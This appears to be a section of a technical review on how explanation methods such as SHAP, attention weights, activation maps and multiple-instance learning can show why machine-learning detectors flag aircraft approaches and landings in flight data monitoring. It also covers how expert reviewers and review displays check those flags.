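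An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data. The fewer cuts it takes to separate a flight from the rest, the higher the flight's anomaly score. That score is not a sum of contributions from individual measurements. The Local Outlier Probability that Oehling and Barry used isn't one either, so their review pilots would have needed extra software to get a ranked list of measurements.

The second method is sometimes designed for one type of detector. Sipple and Youssef mention DIFFI, which was made for isolation forests, and a technique that converts a one-class support vector machine into a neural network before dividing its output. Kernel SHAP works with any detector because it needs only the scores.

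Another option is to train a simpler model to predict the anomaly score and then explain the simpler model. In astronomy, *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026) used decision trees to predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error, then applied a fast version of SHAP to the trees. The SHAP values explain the trees, so they are faithful to the autoencoder only where the trees predict its error accurately. An airline that uses this method should check that accuracy on flagged flights in particular, because they are rare and the trees will have had few to learn from.

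*Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) extends the Shapley formula for Mahalanobis distances to observations arranged in rows and columns. A phase of flight fits this form, with a row for each parameter and a column for each moment.

### Tests against known answers

An attribution can add up exactly to the anomaly score and still be useless, so researchers also test whether it identifies the right parameters, for example by comparing it with a fault that experts understand.

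Sipple and Youssef compared attribution methods on recordings from a small general aviation aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Fuel pressure, normally 50 to 80 psi, reached 80 to 120 psi. Technicians marked which of 16 parameters were relevant to the fault, and the researchers measured how far each method's attributions differed from those labels over 448 anomalous readings. The average difference was 6.0% for integrated gradients, 7.4% for SHAP and 12.8% for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the flagged reading.

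These errors are larger than they look because the technicians' labels add up to only 1 across 16 parameters. An explanation that gave every parameter zero would have an error of 1/16, or 6.25%, which is better than SHAP's result and barely worse than that of integrated gradients. If an attribution is positive and adds up to 1, the largest possible error is 12.5%, so an error of 6.0% means that nearly half of the attribution was misplaced. Integrated gradients did best, but the test doesn't show that it was accurate. Part of the error may be due to the labels, which gave every relevant parameter equal weight.

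In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 215 recordings of a cloud storage system, each with 171 measurements. They caused failures deliberately, so they knew which components were responsible. When they ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to strong detectors' anomaly scores, the rankings were nearly indistinguishable from random.

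The benchmark is demanding because a server failure also affects measurements across the rest of the system. A detector that responds to those effects may have a faithful attribution and still score poorly. The same could happen with flight data from the Tenerife approaches, where an attribution might list the high airspeed and idle engines but not the headwind.

### Tests that remove parameters

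Removal tests can measure faithfulness even when the cause of an anomaly is unknown. The version in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) masks the inputs with the highest attributions, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's predictions get worse. If the predictions hardly change, the attribution did not reflect what the model used.

*NVExplain* (2026) applied a similar test to forecasting models. It took the past readings that each explanation method ranked highest and replaced them with the dataset's average. A method passed if this changed the forecast by at least a set amount, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked readings did. The ranges below cover four datasets, none from aviation.

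| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7–17% |
| Attention weights | 13–54% |
| Integrated gradients | 49–84% |
| TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences | 44–99% |

Attention weights indicate how strongly a network draws on each past reading, and models such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer produce them automatically. The MITRE paper suggests analyzing them to identify what preceded an anomaly. But in this test they did worse than a random ranking on two of the four datasets, so an airline should test them before displaying them as an explanation.

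The results of a removal test, like attributions, depend on what replaces the removed values. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that tests on real data involve such judgment calls, and adds a test on artificial data with a known answer. However, *GroupSegment-SHAP* warns that its own artificial data may favor its method, because the patterns in that data have the structure the method looks for.

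For detectors that rebuild their input, *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces the highlighted parts with their rebuilt values and checks how much the reconstruction error changes. This avoids using an arbitrary average as the replacement. But if the two engines are at 2 and 0 and the model rebuilds both as 1, the total error falls from 2 to 0.5 whichever engine's value the software replaces. In this case, the check would rate an explanation that named only the healthy engine as highly as one that named only the faulty engine.

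Kernel SHAP can also rank the parameters differently when run twice on the same flight, because it usually draws its background set at random. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) instead chose background samples that resembled each anomaly. This reduced the variation in the explanations by about 38% on average across five datasets and ten types of model. Steadier rankings would be easier for analysts to work with, but they can still be wrong. To check stability with little effort, an airline can run the attribution several times on the same flag and show only the parameters that stay near the top.

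### From SHAP to rules for descents

Even a stable and faithful SHAP value is awkward to use because it is a number without a condition attached. In *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification*, Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues (2025) turned SHAP results into if-then rules. They studied 1,094 arrivals at Doha to see which followed a continuous descent, which saves fuel and reduces noise by using little thrust and few level stretches.

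The researchers divided each arrival into segments and rated it "low" if less than 30% of its segments met the standard for a continuous descent. They then took these steps:

1. Train a classifier called CatBoost to separate "low" from other arrivals, using 11 flight features and 18 weather features.
2. Rank the features by their average SHAP value and keep the top three: average descent rate, number of segments and average change of heading.
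3. Divide each feature into three overlapping ranges, such as low, medium and high. (Ranges of this kind are what make the rules "fuzzy".)
4. Assign each arrival to its best-fitting range on each feature, and write a rule for each combination that occurred.

The resulting 14 rules were right 90.5% of the time. CatBoost achieved 90.8% with the same three features and 92.2% with all 29. Most of the 1.7-point loss in accuracy therefore came from dropping features, and only 0.3 points came from using rules instead of CatBoost.

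All 14 rules reduce to one sentence: an arrival rates "low" unless it has few segments and either more than slight changes of heading or a descent rate that is medium or high. An analyst can check that against a flight in seconds, but can't check 29 SHAP values that quickly.

However, the rules reveal less about flying than the accuracy suggests. The rating is the number of compliant segments divided by the total number of segments, so the segment count, one of the three main "predictors", is part of the rating's definition. SHAP can correctly show that the classifier relied on this count without showing that the count affects how well crews descend. The rules also form a second classifier rather than an explanation of CatBoost. The researchers compared the rules' outputs with the ratings, not with how CatBoost made its predictions.

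This task also differed from anomaly detection because every arrival in the training data had a rating. An airline could try the same approach on flagged flights by using "flagged" and "not flagged" as the ratings, but rare combinations of feature ranges would be a problem. Three features with three ranges each allow 27 combinations, and the Doha arrivals produced rules for only 14. An arrival with a high descent rate and many segments matches none of these rules, and the flights that an anomaly detector flags are the most likely to have no matching rule.

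## How can an explanation show when a flight began to go wrong?

An analyst can learn from Shapley values that speed contributed most to a flag and still not know when the problem started. If the speed rose only in the last mile, a gust could explain it. If the aircraft was already fast ten miles from the runway, the analyst should look at what the crew or the controller did there.

Some methods give each moment of a flight its own number, which software can show as a colored strip or a curve beneath the traces. The numbers mean different things:

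| Method | Number at each moment | How it relates to the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A share of 100% | Sets how heavily the model weights that moment |
| Class activation map | A positive or negative amount | The amounts average to the score for an event |
| Multiple-instance learning | A probability | The highest one becomes the flight's probability |

All three usually work with classifiers, which learn from past flights that someone has labeled, for instance as hard or normal landings. All three therefore explain known kinds of events. A flag from an anomaly detector often has no such label, so an airline would have to find and label similar flights before using any of them.

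### Attention on a landing

Suppose a model reads three moments just before touchdown, each with its own height, pitch, vertical speed and so on. A network turns the readings at each moment, with some context from other moments, into a list of numbers h. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) gives a common formula for the next step:

eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + U q)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

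Here q represents the pattern the model scores each moment against, and the model learns v, W and U in training. If three moments have raw scores e of 1, 2 and 4, their attention weights α are about 4%, 11% and 84%. The model makes its prediction from the weighted average of the three moments. The analyst sees the weights as a strip that is darkest at the last moment.

The weights always add up to 100%, so the strip shades some moment darkest even when the landing was uneventful. It also doesn't show whether that moment raised or lowered the predicted chance of a hard landing.

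A moment with a high attention weight may also have little influence on the prediction. Suppose one moment gets 80% of the attention and, before weighting, pushes the prediction toward "hard landing" by 0.1, while another gets 20% and pushes it by 3. After weighting, they contribute 0.08 and 0.6, so the moment with less attention has far more influence. Neighboring moments in flight data are also nearly identical, so a model could put most of its attention on either of two neighbors and make almost the same prediction.

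Researchers have found both problems in models that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, compared attention with two measures of a word's influence, the gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to the word) and how much the prediction changed without the word. Attention didn't correlate consistently with either, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), and very different attention weights often gave similar predictions.

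Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. But they also found alternative weights in one of those tests. *The elephant in the interpretability room* argues for methods that measure each input's influence directly. Such methods also seem the better default for flight data, given how poorly attention did in the *NVExplain* tests. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports experiments in which attention was unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance, even on tasks where it does track influence.

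Plausible explanations for an attention map are easy to find. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026) describes a fault-detection model whose attention concentrates on takeoff preparation and landing. The paper's explanation is that mechanical and thermal stress in those phases exposes faults. That may be right, but many readings also change most in those phases, which could draw the model's attention on healthy flights too.

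### Activation maps and hard landings

A convolutional network slides small filters along the recording, and each filter responds where it meets a certain pattern. A class activation map multiplies each response f by the weight w that the network gives that filter when scoring an event:

map(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + …

In the standard version, the map's average over time equals the event's score, apart from a constant. Suppose one filter responds to a fast descent and has a weight of 2 for "hard landing", and another responds to the nose coming up and has a weight of −1.

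| Seconds before touchdown | Fast-descent response | Nose-up response | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The score is the average, 1.25. The analyst would see the strongest evidence for a hard landing at three seconds and slight evidence against it at one second. Unlike attention weights, these amounts are actual shares of the score. The timing is less exact than it looks because a filter responds to a stretch of readings, so the peak may come when a pattern is complete, some time after it began.

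Li, Shang and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to flight data in *IMTCN*. Recorders store different parameters at different rates, so the model uses a separate network for each rate. It identifies the parameters and moments that contributed most to an event. On 37,943 Airbus A320 flights, it outperformed earlier models at classifying exceedances and at predicting them two and four seconds ahead.

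SDTAN, another model for hard landings, uses attention over intervals of time and has a module that selects parameters. Shang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply attention to both moments and parameters in *A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction*. Their model has two parallel branches, one encoding the data by time and the other by parameter. The branches each apply attention in two stages, in opposite orders, so the analyst gets one set of weights for moments and another for parameters. On 37,920 flights, the model beat other recent models on precision (the share of its predicted hard landings that were real) and recall (the share of real hard landings it found).

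An accelerometer already records a hard landing, so the main reason to use a model afterward is to explain it. But the evidence for the explanations is much weaker than the evidence for the predictions. Both studies rely on case studies of individual flights, and Shang and colleagues report only that the highlighted moments and parameters were "strongly correlated" with hard landings. A stronger test would be to have experts mark the important moments on many flights before seeing which moments the model highlighted.

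The predictions may also be less reliable on smaller datasets. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran earlier models on 704 landings. IMTCN was right 66% of the time, SDTAN 80% and a plain convolutional network 77%. Calling every landing normal would have been right about 60% of the time. The researchers attribute IMTCN's result to the small dataset, since the model has many weights to learn. An airline with only a few hundred hard landings would have the same problem, and even a faithful explanation would be little help to its analysts if the prediction was poor.

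Xu and colleagues also point out that experts still have to work out from the highlighted regions what the crew did. The choice of axis can make this harder. *CCAN* (2025) criticizes recent models for emphasizing time and neglecting altitude. Three seconds before touchdown, one aircraft may be starting its flare while another is nearly level above the runway, so the same mark on the strip can fall in different stages of the landing.

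### Looking for precursors 25 miles out

An approach that is too fast at 1,000 feet can start to go wrong much earlier. In *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017), a researcher at NASA Ames looked for precursors, events earlier in the flight that correlate with the excess speed. Each flight was labeled only by whether it had been too fast, with no precursors marked in the data.

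Multiple-instance learning is designed for this situation. It treats the flight as a "bag" of moments and assumes that a bad flight contains at least one bad moment, while a good flight contains none. The model works in four steps:

1. Read about 60 parameters at every quarter mile, starting 25 miles from the runway.
2. Update a memory of the flight so far, using a recurrent neural network.
3. Turn that memory into a probability p that the flight will be too fast.
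4. Take the highest probability as the result for the whole flight.

In training, the model adjusts itself to reduce the error

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where ŷ is the highest p, and y is 1 for a fast flight and 0 for a normal one. Suppose the probabilities along a flight are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40, so ŷ is 0.70. If the flight was normal, training pushes the 0.70 down, and eventually every moment has to be low. If the flight was fast, one high moment is enough. Training therefore doesn't require the model to mark the earliest sign of trouble, and the curve may rise well after the problem began.

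Each probability on the curve depends only on data up to that moment. If the curve rises at ten miles, the model has detected something at or before ten miles that correlates with a fast approach. Analysts can't assume the same of attention weights, because some networks also use later readings to calculate the weight of an early moment.

The data included about 500 fast flights by Airbus A319s and A320s. To exclude brief gusts, Janakiraman counted a flight as fast only if its speed stayed above the target plus a tolerance for a mile on either side of the 1,000-foot point. On unseen flights, the model's AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen fast flight scores above a randomly chosen normal one) was 0.984. It was 0.945 without the memory and 0.828 for an earlier NASA method. AUC measures how well the model separates fast flights from normal ones, but not whether it marks the right moments.

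Four flights better illustrate what an analyst would see. The model classified all four as too fast, but only two were.

| What happened before 1,000 feet | Actually too fast? |
|---|---|
| Final flaps came late | Yes |
| Speed reference and engine speed were too high about 10 miles out, then corrected; flaps came late | Yes |
| Speed reference and engine speed were too high about 10 miles out, then corrected | No |
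| Final flaps came late | No |

The mistake on the third flight is arguably useful. The curve rose when the speed reference was too high and fell after the correction, so an analyst could see both the problem and the recovery. The mistake on the fourth flight is just an error, since the speed was normal throughout.

The curve gives only one number per moment, so someone still has to look at the traces to see which parameter was unusual. The dissertation *Deep learning models for aircraft landing safety assessment* also deals with high-speed events, and its aim was to find both the time of a precursor and the parameters associated with it.

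### A class name from a learned map

NASA has also tried giving the analyst the name of a problem. Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning*, presented a model called RESAD, short for Robust and Explainable Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection. It takes 160 seconds of an approach, recorded around 1,000 feet, and assigns it to one of four classes:

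| Class | Meaning | Share of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None of the three anomalies below | 66.7% |
| Speed | Speed departed from the landing target | 22.9% |
| Path | Aircraft departed significantly from the glide slope | 7.2% |
| Control | Flaps came late | 3.2% |

The training set had 18,313 approaches with 19 parameters each, and the test set had another 6,105. "Semi-supervised" means that the model learns from a few flights that experts have labeled and many that they haven't. It compresses each flight into 256 numbers, which work as coordinates in a learned space. Training balances three aims:

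objective = w₁ × classification + w₂ × arrangement + w₃ × reconstruction

The classification part measures errors on the labeled flights. The arrangement part pulls flights of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The reconstruction part measures how well the model can rebuild the original recording from the 256 numbers, as an autoencoder does. The researchers choose the weights w.

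The arrangement part also needs classes for the unlabeled flights, which it gets by spreading labels between similar flights. Suppose an unlabeled flight has a similarity of 6 to a flight labeled as a speed anomaly, 3 to one labeled as nominal and 1 to one labeled as a path anomaly. Dividing each similarity by the total gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for those classes. The full method repeats this through chains of similar flights until the probabilities settle, then moves flights toward others that probably share their class.

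Flights that RESAD can't classify confidently form a group between the classes. In NASA's test, this group included 570 of the 6,105 flights, compared with 1,350 for a version of RESAD without the reconstruction part. With at most 1,000 labeled flights, RESAD was also more accurate than Janakiraman's model, which can't use unlabeled flights.

A related NASA system keeps only the first two parts of the objective. Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues report in *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation* that the system reached 75% accuracy with 200 labeled flights and more than 85% with 600. Both label counts are small, but classifying every flight as nominal would already give about 67% accuracy. Speed anomalies were the hardest to distinguish from nominal flights.

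In its slides, the team uses the name "explainability" for the part of the objective that arranges the space. That part makes the space tidier, but a class name explains little about one flight. From the label "speed", an analyst can't tell how large the deviation was, when it began, or even whether the aircraft was too fast or too slow. An ordinary exceedance rule would give the analyst more information.

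The classes also leave out combinations of anomalies. To simplify testing, the researchers used only flights with at most one type. Janakiraman's fast flights with late flaps would belong to both "speed" and "control", and so would many of the unstable approaches that analysts most need to understand. New kinds of problem are even harder to handle, because a model trained on fixed classes will usually label them nominal or assign them to one of its existing classes.

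The learned space could be more useful than the class names, because software could use it to find the labeled flights nearest to the flagged one and show the analyst what reviewers concluded about them. NASA lists search among the uses of RESAD. Other researchers can test such ideas on a larger public dataset of about 99,000 approaches, the *Curated 4 Class Anomaly Detection Data Set* (Matthews, 2022).

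### Early signs that may be symptoms

If flaps come late and the aircraft is then too fast at 1,000 feet, the delay may have kept the speed up, because flaps add drag. But pilots must not extend flaps above a certain speed, so an aircraft that is already fast can also cause the delay. Janakiraman raises this possibility for the second flight in the table, where the speed had been high since about ten miles out.

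Late flaps correlate strongly with fast approaches. One mile before the 1,000-foot point, crews had set final flaps on about 85% of normal flights but only 12% of fast ones. Even so, most approaches with late flaps probably end normally. Suppose 1% of 10,000 approaches are too fast. Then 88 of the 100 fast flights would have late flaps, and so would 1,485 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 6% of the flights with late flaps (88 of 1,573) would be too fast.

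An analyst can check the order of events by looking at the speed just before crews normally select final flaps. If the fast flights were already fast by then, the late flaps were at least partly a symptom, and training crews to select them sooner may not help. If the speeds were normal until the flaps were due, the delay is more likely to be the cause. This check can't rule out a common cause, such as a late instruction from a controller that kept the speed up and distracted the crew.

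A model trained to recognize an outcome may also highlight the outcome itself. Airspeed would be a trivial "precursor" of excessive airspeed, so Janakiraman removed it before training, along with ground speed and other closely related parameters. Pitch, angle of attack and weight remained, and a network can partly reconstruct airspeed from those. Janakiraman notes that the model still identified the moments of high speed. A curve that rises just before 1,000 feet may therefore show only that the aircraft is too fast at that moment.

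For hard landings, the corresponding danger is that a model simply detects the jolt at touchdown. Xu and colleagues defined a hard landing as one with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g, and ended their data when all the wheels were on the ground to exclude later signals. But an airliner's main wheels normally touch down before its nose wheel, so the jolt may already have happened by then. The accuracies of 66% to 80% suggest that the earlier models weren't simply detecting the jolt, but ending the data at first contact would be safer.

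### A causal analysis that doesn't test causes

*Automated Anomaly Detection and Causal Analysis for Civil Aviation Using QAR Data* (2025) goes further and assigns a cause to each event. The study used approaches from 487 flights by one type of aircraft. Its method has four steps:

1. A decision-tree model, XGBoost, classifies each moment as normal or as one of several standard exceedances.
2. SHAP ranks the parameters by how much they contributed to that classification.
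3. The researchers remove from the chart the parameters that define the exceedance.
4. They sort the leading parameters that remain into "human" and "environmental" factors, and take the cause from that.

The paper openly states its main assumption, that a parameter's contribution to the prediction is also its contribution to causing the event, but the method doesn't test it. The model classifies each moment from readings at that same moment, so it can't even show that the supposed cause came before the event.

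In the paper's example of a high descent rate between 2,000 and 1,000 feet, SHAP ranked descent rate and height highest, as it should, because they define the event. After removing those two from the chart, the researchers found flight path angle, engine speed and fuel flow among the leading parameters. They classed these as human factors and concluded that people had caused the event.

But flight path angle is nearly another name for descent rate:

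descent rate = groundspeed × tan(path angle)

An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the study's limit for a mild exceedance, must have a path angle of about 6 degrees if its groundspeed is 140 knots. The angle therefore describes the steep descent but doesn't explain it. Low engine power also often accompanies such a descent, whether the crew misjudged it or a controller kept the aircraft high for too long. Janakiraman at least removed airspeed before training. In this study, the researchers removed the defining parameters only from the chart, so the model still used them.

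In another example, the aircraft left the glide slope. The leading parameters that remained were sideways deviation from the runway beam, speed relative to the target, and rudder position. The researchers again blamed human factors, but all three parameters can change when the wind does, as in the sudden wind shift on the Detroit approach. In a third example, wind speed was among the parameters, and the researchers concluded that human and environmental factors had combined.

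The study shows that one model can detect several types of exceedance at once, with more than 90% accuracy. According to the paper, most of that accuracy comes from recognizing normal data. Existing rules already detect these exceedances. The study reports no comparison between the causes it identifies and crew reports or expert findings.

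## What do review screens show, and what can analysts tell the model?

An analyst still has to look at the recording to check any explanation of a flag. Early in the MIT project, Li found that experts needed at least 30 minutes per flight on average, because each flight came with 51 separate parameter plots. At that pace, an analyst would need at least five hours to review the ten flags a day that Oehling and Barry's detector would have produced at its lower cutoff. Better displays and models that learn from earlier reviews can shorten this work.

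### Displays and the questions they help answer

Traditional FDM software plots each parameter against time, and the analyst has to know from experience what a normal plot looks like. Li drew the flagged flight in red over blue percentile bands, so the analyst can see where its values left the usual range.

Percentile bands don't work for switches such as the autopilot, which is either on or off, because the band either fills the whole plot or shrinks to a line. For these parameters, Li drew a separate strip for each setting, with a height that shows the share of flights in that setting at each distance from the runway. If the "on" strip shrinks from 80% of flights at four miles to 15% at one mile, most crews disconnect the autopilot between those points, so disconnecting it at two miles is not unusual.

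| Display | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Parameter trace over percentile bands | Where did this reading leave the usual range? |
| Distribution of settings | How many other flights had this switch or flap setting at this point? |
| Speed and flap chart | Did the crew slow down and extend the flaps in time? |
| Autopilot mode chart | Which modes were active, and in what order did they change? |
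| Map | Did the aircraft change runway or take an unusual path? |
| Animation | What did the instruments show the crew, and how quickly did things happen? |

### Li's color-coded grid

Li also wanted to save analysts from paging through dozens of plots, and built a grid with a row for each parameter and a column for each distance from touchdown. The grid includes parameters that experts don't consider important, because an anomaly may lie in one of them. Green blocks are normal, red blocks are abnormal and yellow blocks are in between. Clicking on a block opens the full plot for that parameter.

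On one flagged approach, the rows for roll and vertical speed had large red areas. The plots confirmed that the aircraft had been descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute at 3,000 feet, with its engines at idle. The grid can point an analyst to the unusual roll, but it doesn't give a reason for it. One reviewer, a pilot, thought the aircraft might have been turning deliberately to lengthen its path and lose height.

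The colors come from the model of typical flight states that Li built by clustering individual moments. For a reading x, the model computes

p(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + …

where each g is a bell curve for one typical state and each w is that state's weight. The software ranks these values. Those in the top half are green, the lowest 5% are red, and the rest shade from one color to the other. As with the percentile bands, an ordinary flight will therefore show some red, about two or three blocks at a typical distance if the grid has 51 rows.

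The ranking is also distorted by how much each parameter normally varies, because p is the height of a curve, and a parameter that varies a lot has a low, wide curve. Suppose two parameters have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the model's units. The first has a p of 0.40 when it is exactly average, while the second has a p of 0.54 when it is two standard deviations off, so the grid would color the unusual reading greener than the average one. Ranking each parameter only against its own past values would fix this.

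Li tested the displays with four airline pilots who had FDM experience. Each pilot reviewed the same 16 flagged flights online, four in each of four formats. The plots showed either the bands or only the median, with or without the grid. After each flight, the pilots rated how satisfied they were with the ease of the task and the time it took.

The pilots expressed less dissatisfaction on both counts when they had the grid. The bands made no obvious difference, and some pilots preferred the simpler plots with only the median. Li concludes that the grid reduced review time, but the test measured the pilots' satisfaction with the time, not the time itself. It also did not measure whether they reached better conclusions. With 16 ratings per format, Li sensibly ran no statistical tests. The grid is worth trying based on these results, though they are weak evidence that it works.

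The same test helps with a question that Oehling and Barry left open, which is how far expert reviewers agree. Li measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Flights flagged by | Agreement that the flight was abnormal | Agreement that it was hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Both of Li's methods | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Clustering of whole approaches only | 0.27 | 0.20 |
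| Clustering of individual moments only | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These figures are low. Each pilot saw a given flight in a different format, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the pilots' comments suggest that they also applied different standards. On one approach, two pilots objected that the engines had stayed at idle until about two miles out and that the aircraft was not stable at 1,000 feet. The other two noticed an odd vertical speed and a spike in brake pressure but rated the flight normal. One of these two pointed out that the descent had settled by about 700 feet and that the spike could be an automatic system test. An agreed rule about when an approach must be stable might have resolved this disagreement, but a clearer plot would not have.

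### Two detectors and 25,519 approaches

Because reviewers disagree and no list of true anomalies exists, researchers often compare detectors with one another. In *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, a joint NASA and MIT study, Das, Li and colleagues (2012) ran three detectors on the last six miles of 25,519 approaches to one European airport.

The first method was ClusterAD, Li's method for clustering whole approaches. The second was NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD), a one-class support vector machine that also compares the order in which crews change switches and modes. The third was an airline's exceedance software, which graded events from Level 1 (minor) to Level 3 (severe). It found Level 3 events on 729 flights and Level 1 events on 18,888, about three-quarters of the total.

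The researchers set each detector to flag roughly the top 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of flights:

| Setting | ClusterAD flags | MKAD flags | Flagged by both | ClusterAD flags with a Level 3 event | MKAD flags with a Level 3 event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 203 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| 3% | 753 | 704 | 147 | 93 | 31 |
| 5% | 1,271 | 1,206 | 355 | 143 | 53 |
| 10% | 2,539 | 2,483 | 955 | 220 | 86 |

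At the 1% setting, only 33 flights appeared on both MKAD's and ClusterAD's lists. Chance would produce about two, but an airline that switched detectors would still replace most of its flags. An analyst therefore needs to know which detector produced a flag and what kind of anomaly it responds to. For example, at the 10% setting MKAD flagged 103 automatic landings and ClusterAD only 20, because automatic landings involve unusual sequences of modes, which MKAD is more sensitive to.

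Neither detector could replace the exceedance rules. Of the 729 flights with Level 3 events, MKAD's top 10% included 86, barely more than the 73 or so that a random tenth of all flights would include. ClusterAD's top 10% included 220. Li later clustered individual moments in the same data and found about 70% of the 729 flights.

The detectors missed many events because the deviations were brief. The exceedance software caught one landing that they missed, which had a high pitch rate and a risk of striking the tail. Pitch rate was not among the detectors' inputs, and most of the other parameters stayed inside the bands for most of the approach. An analyst who saw only plots of those parameters would probably have found them reassuring.

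Some of the flagged flights had corrupted recordings, in which a parameter was missing values or was off by a constant amount. The researchers couldn't filter these out in advance without setting a normal range for every parameter. ClusterAD flagged more of them than MKAD did, but the paper gives the shares only in a bar chart whose scale stops at 25%. Percentile bands can help analysts recognize the constant offsets, because a trace that runs parallel to the band at a fixed distance looks more like a sensor offset than anything a crew would do.

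### Three flights as the experts read them

Das and colleagues reviewed flagged flights with experts, using speed and flap charts, autopilot mode charts and traces plotted over percentile bands. They added maps and wind plots where these helped.

Both detectors flagged one fast approach at every setting, although the exceedance software had recorded only five Level 1 events, which an airline would normally not review. The aircraft was slower than most at first, and the crew added power and then lowered the nose. Its target speed was 140 knots, compared with 126 to 130 for most flights, and it exceeded that target. Weather data showed almost no wind, so the experts ruled out wind as the cause. They thought the crew should ideally have gone around, and that the same speed and power could lead to an overrun on a shorter runway.

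**A flight with unusual mode changes.** The mode chart showed that the crew had disconnected the autopilot, then switched the flight directors (which display the pitch and bank to fly) off and on again. The experts first suspected a late change to the parallel runway, since crews do this when they line up with a new one, but the map showed no change. They then decided that the crew had probably disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand once they saw the runway. The wind plot showed strong winds, which had disturbed the rudder and the accelerations and explained much of the other unusual data. Wind was not one of the detectors' inputs.

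The last example is an automatic landing in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile. Procedures require crews to start such an approach with two autopilots engaged, so that the landing can continue if one fails. This crew used only one. MKAD flagged the flight, and only one other automatic landing in the data had the same problem. A pilot can spot it immediately on a mode chart, but speed and height traces would not show it.

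### Flight animation

An animation recreates the cockpit instruments, controls and outside view from the recorded data. *Animating the Data* (Adams, 2017) describes a survey in which more than half of the responding airlines and other organizations used animation to investigate accidents and incidents. Training was the next most common use.

Several users told Adams that a flight is easier to understand from an animation than from graphs or tables. An FDM manager at an Asia-Pacific airline said someone reading a spreadsheet can picture what happened but has no idea how long it lasted. A manager at a European airline group said people looking at a graph often miss things they hadn't thought to check. At a South American airline, the gatekeeper uses animations to debrief pilots.

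Airlines animate only a fraction of their flights. The Asia-Pacific airline animated 10 to 15 a month out of about 12,000, and the South American one about 10 a day out of 800. An African operator animated roughly one flight in ten, starting about a minute before touchdown. At 140 knots, the aircraft is then 2.3 miles from the runway, so an analyst would not see a speed problem that began ten miles out, as it did on two of Janakiraman's flights.

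A smooth animation can also look more accurate than its data. Older recorders store position at low resolution, and software has to estimate the path between the recorded points. The European manager called getting the flight path right the "number one challenge". To tell whether an aircraft was left of the centerline, an analyst should also check the recorded beam deviation.

The evidence for animation consists of users' opinions. Adams works for the consultancy that helped run the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. Animation also doesn't explain an anomaly score unless the software marks the parameters and moments that raised it.

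### What commercial tools show for a machine-learning flag

Vendors describe their graphs and event lists in detail, but say little about how an analyst would see the reason for a machine-learning flag.

Acron Aviation's *Flight Data Connect* offers interactive graphs, maps, 3D flight paths, airport weather reports and more than 750 configurable events. An airline can compare its safety figures with a database of over 45 million flights. The product page mentions that machine learning contributes to the results, but doesn't describe an anomaly score or a list of contributing parameters. According to the company's January 2025 brochure for airlines, human analysts validate events, "backed-up by data science algorithms". According to its brochure for business jets, a team uses machine learning to report trends to customers. This suggests that customers get the algorithm's findings at least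 partly through a person, who could explain them.

Boeing's FDM software grades events as low, medium or high and animates flights. It also lists all of a flight's events in one row, which makes flights with several events easier to notice. Such a list would have helped with the A320 approach in Oehling and Barry's study that triggered five medium exceedances and went unreviewed. Boeing cites "extensive usability research" with customers as a basis for the list, but gives no results. It describes anomaly detection only for its separate maintenance product, Insight Accelerator.

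Two other vendors have claimed to offer something closer to an explanation. L3Harris' *How Data Science is creating safer skies through flight data monitoring* describes a model that predicts what an aircraft will do over the next seconds or minutes and flags large departures from the prediction. The company said the tool could also identify which parameters were "behaving strangely", which could save significant time in finding a faulty part. The article reports no test of either claim. L3Harris has since sold the business that included flight data analytics (L3Harris, 2025).

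Aircraft IT's *FlightScanner (Next Generation FDM/FOQA)* describes a product that compares two sets of flights, such as long and short landings, and finds the main parameters that separate them. The vendor says airlines can use this to learn what "really affects" their operations, but the description offers no test of that causal claim. Such a comparison could easily identify a symptom rather than a cause, as the causal study of exceedances did with flight path angle.

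Research systems such as *GURU* (2026) go further. Its dashboard for unusual air traffic labels each anomaly as a data quality, operations, safety or routing issue. It also shows a confidence value and the evidence for each label, and suggests a possible response. An analyst could use the "data quality" label to deal with corrupted recordings first. The developers have replayed recorded traffic through the system but have not yet evaluated it under realistic operating conditions.

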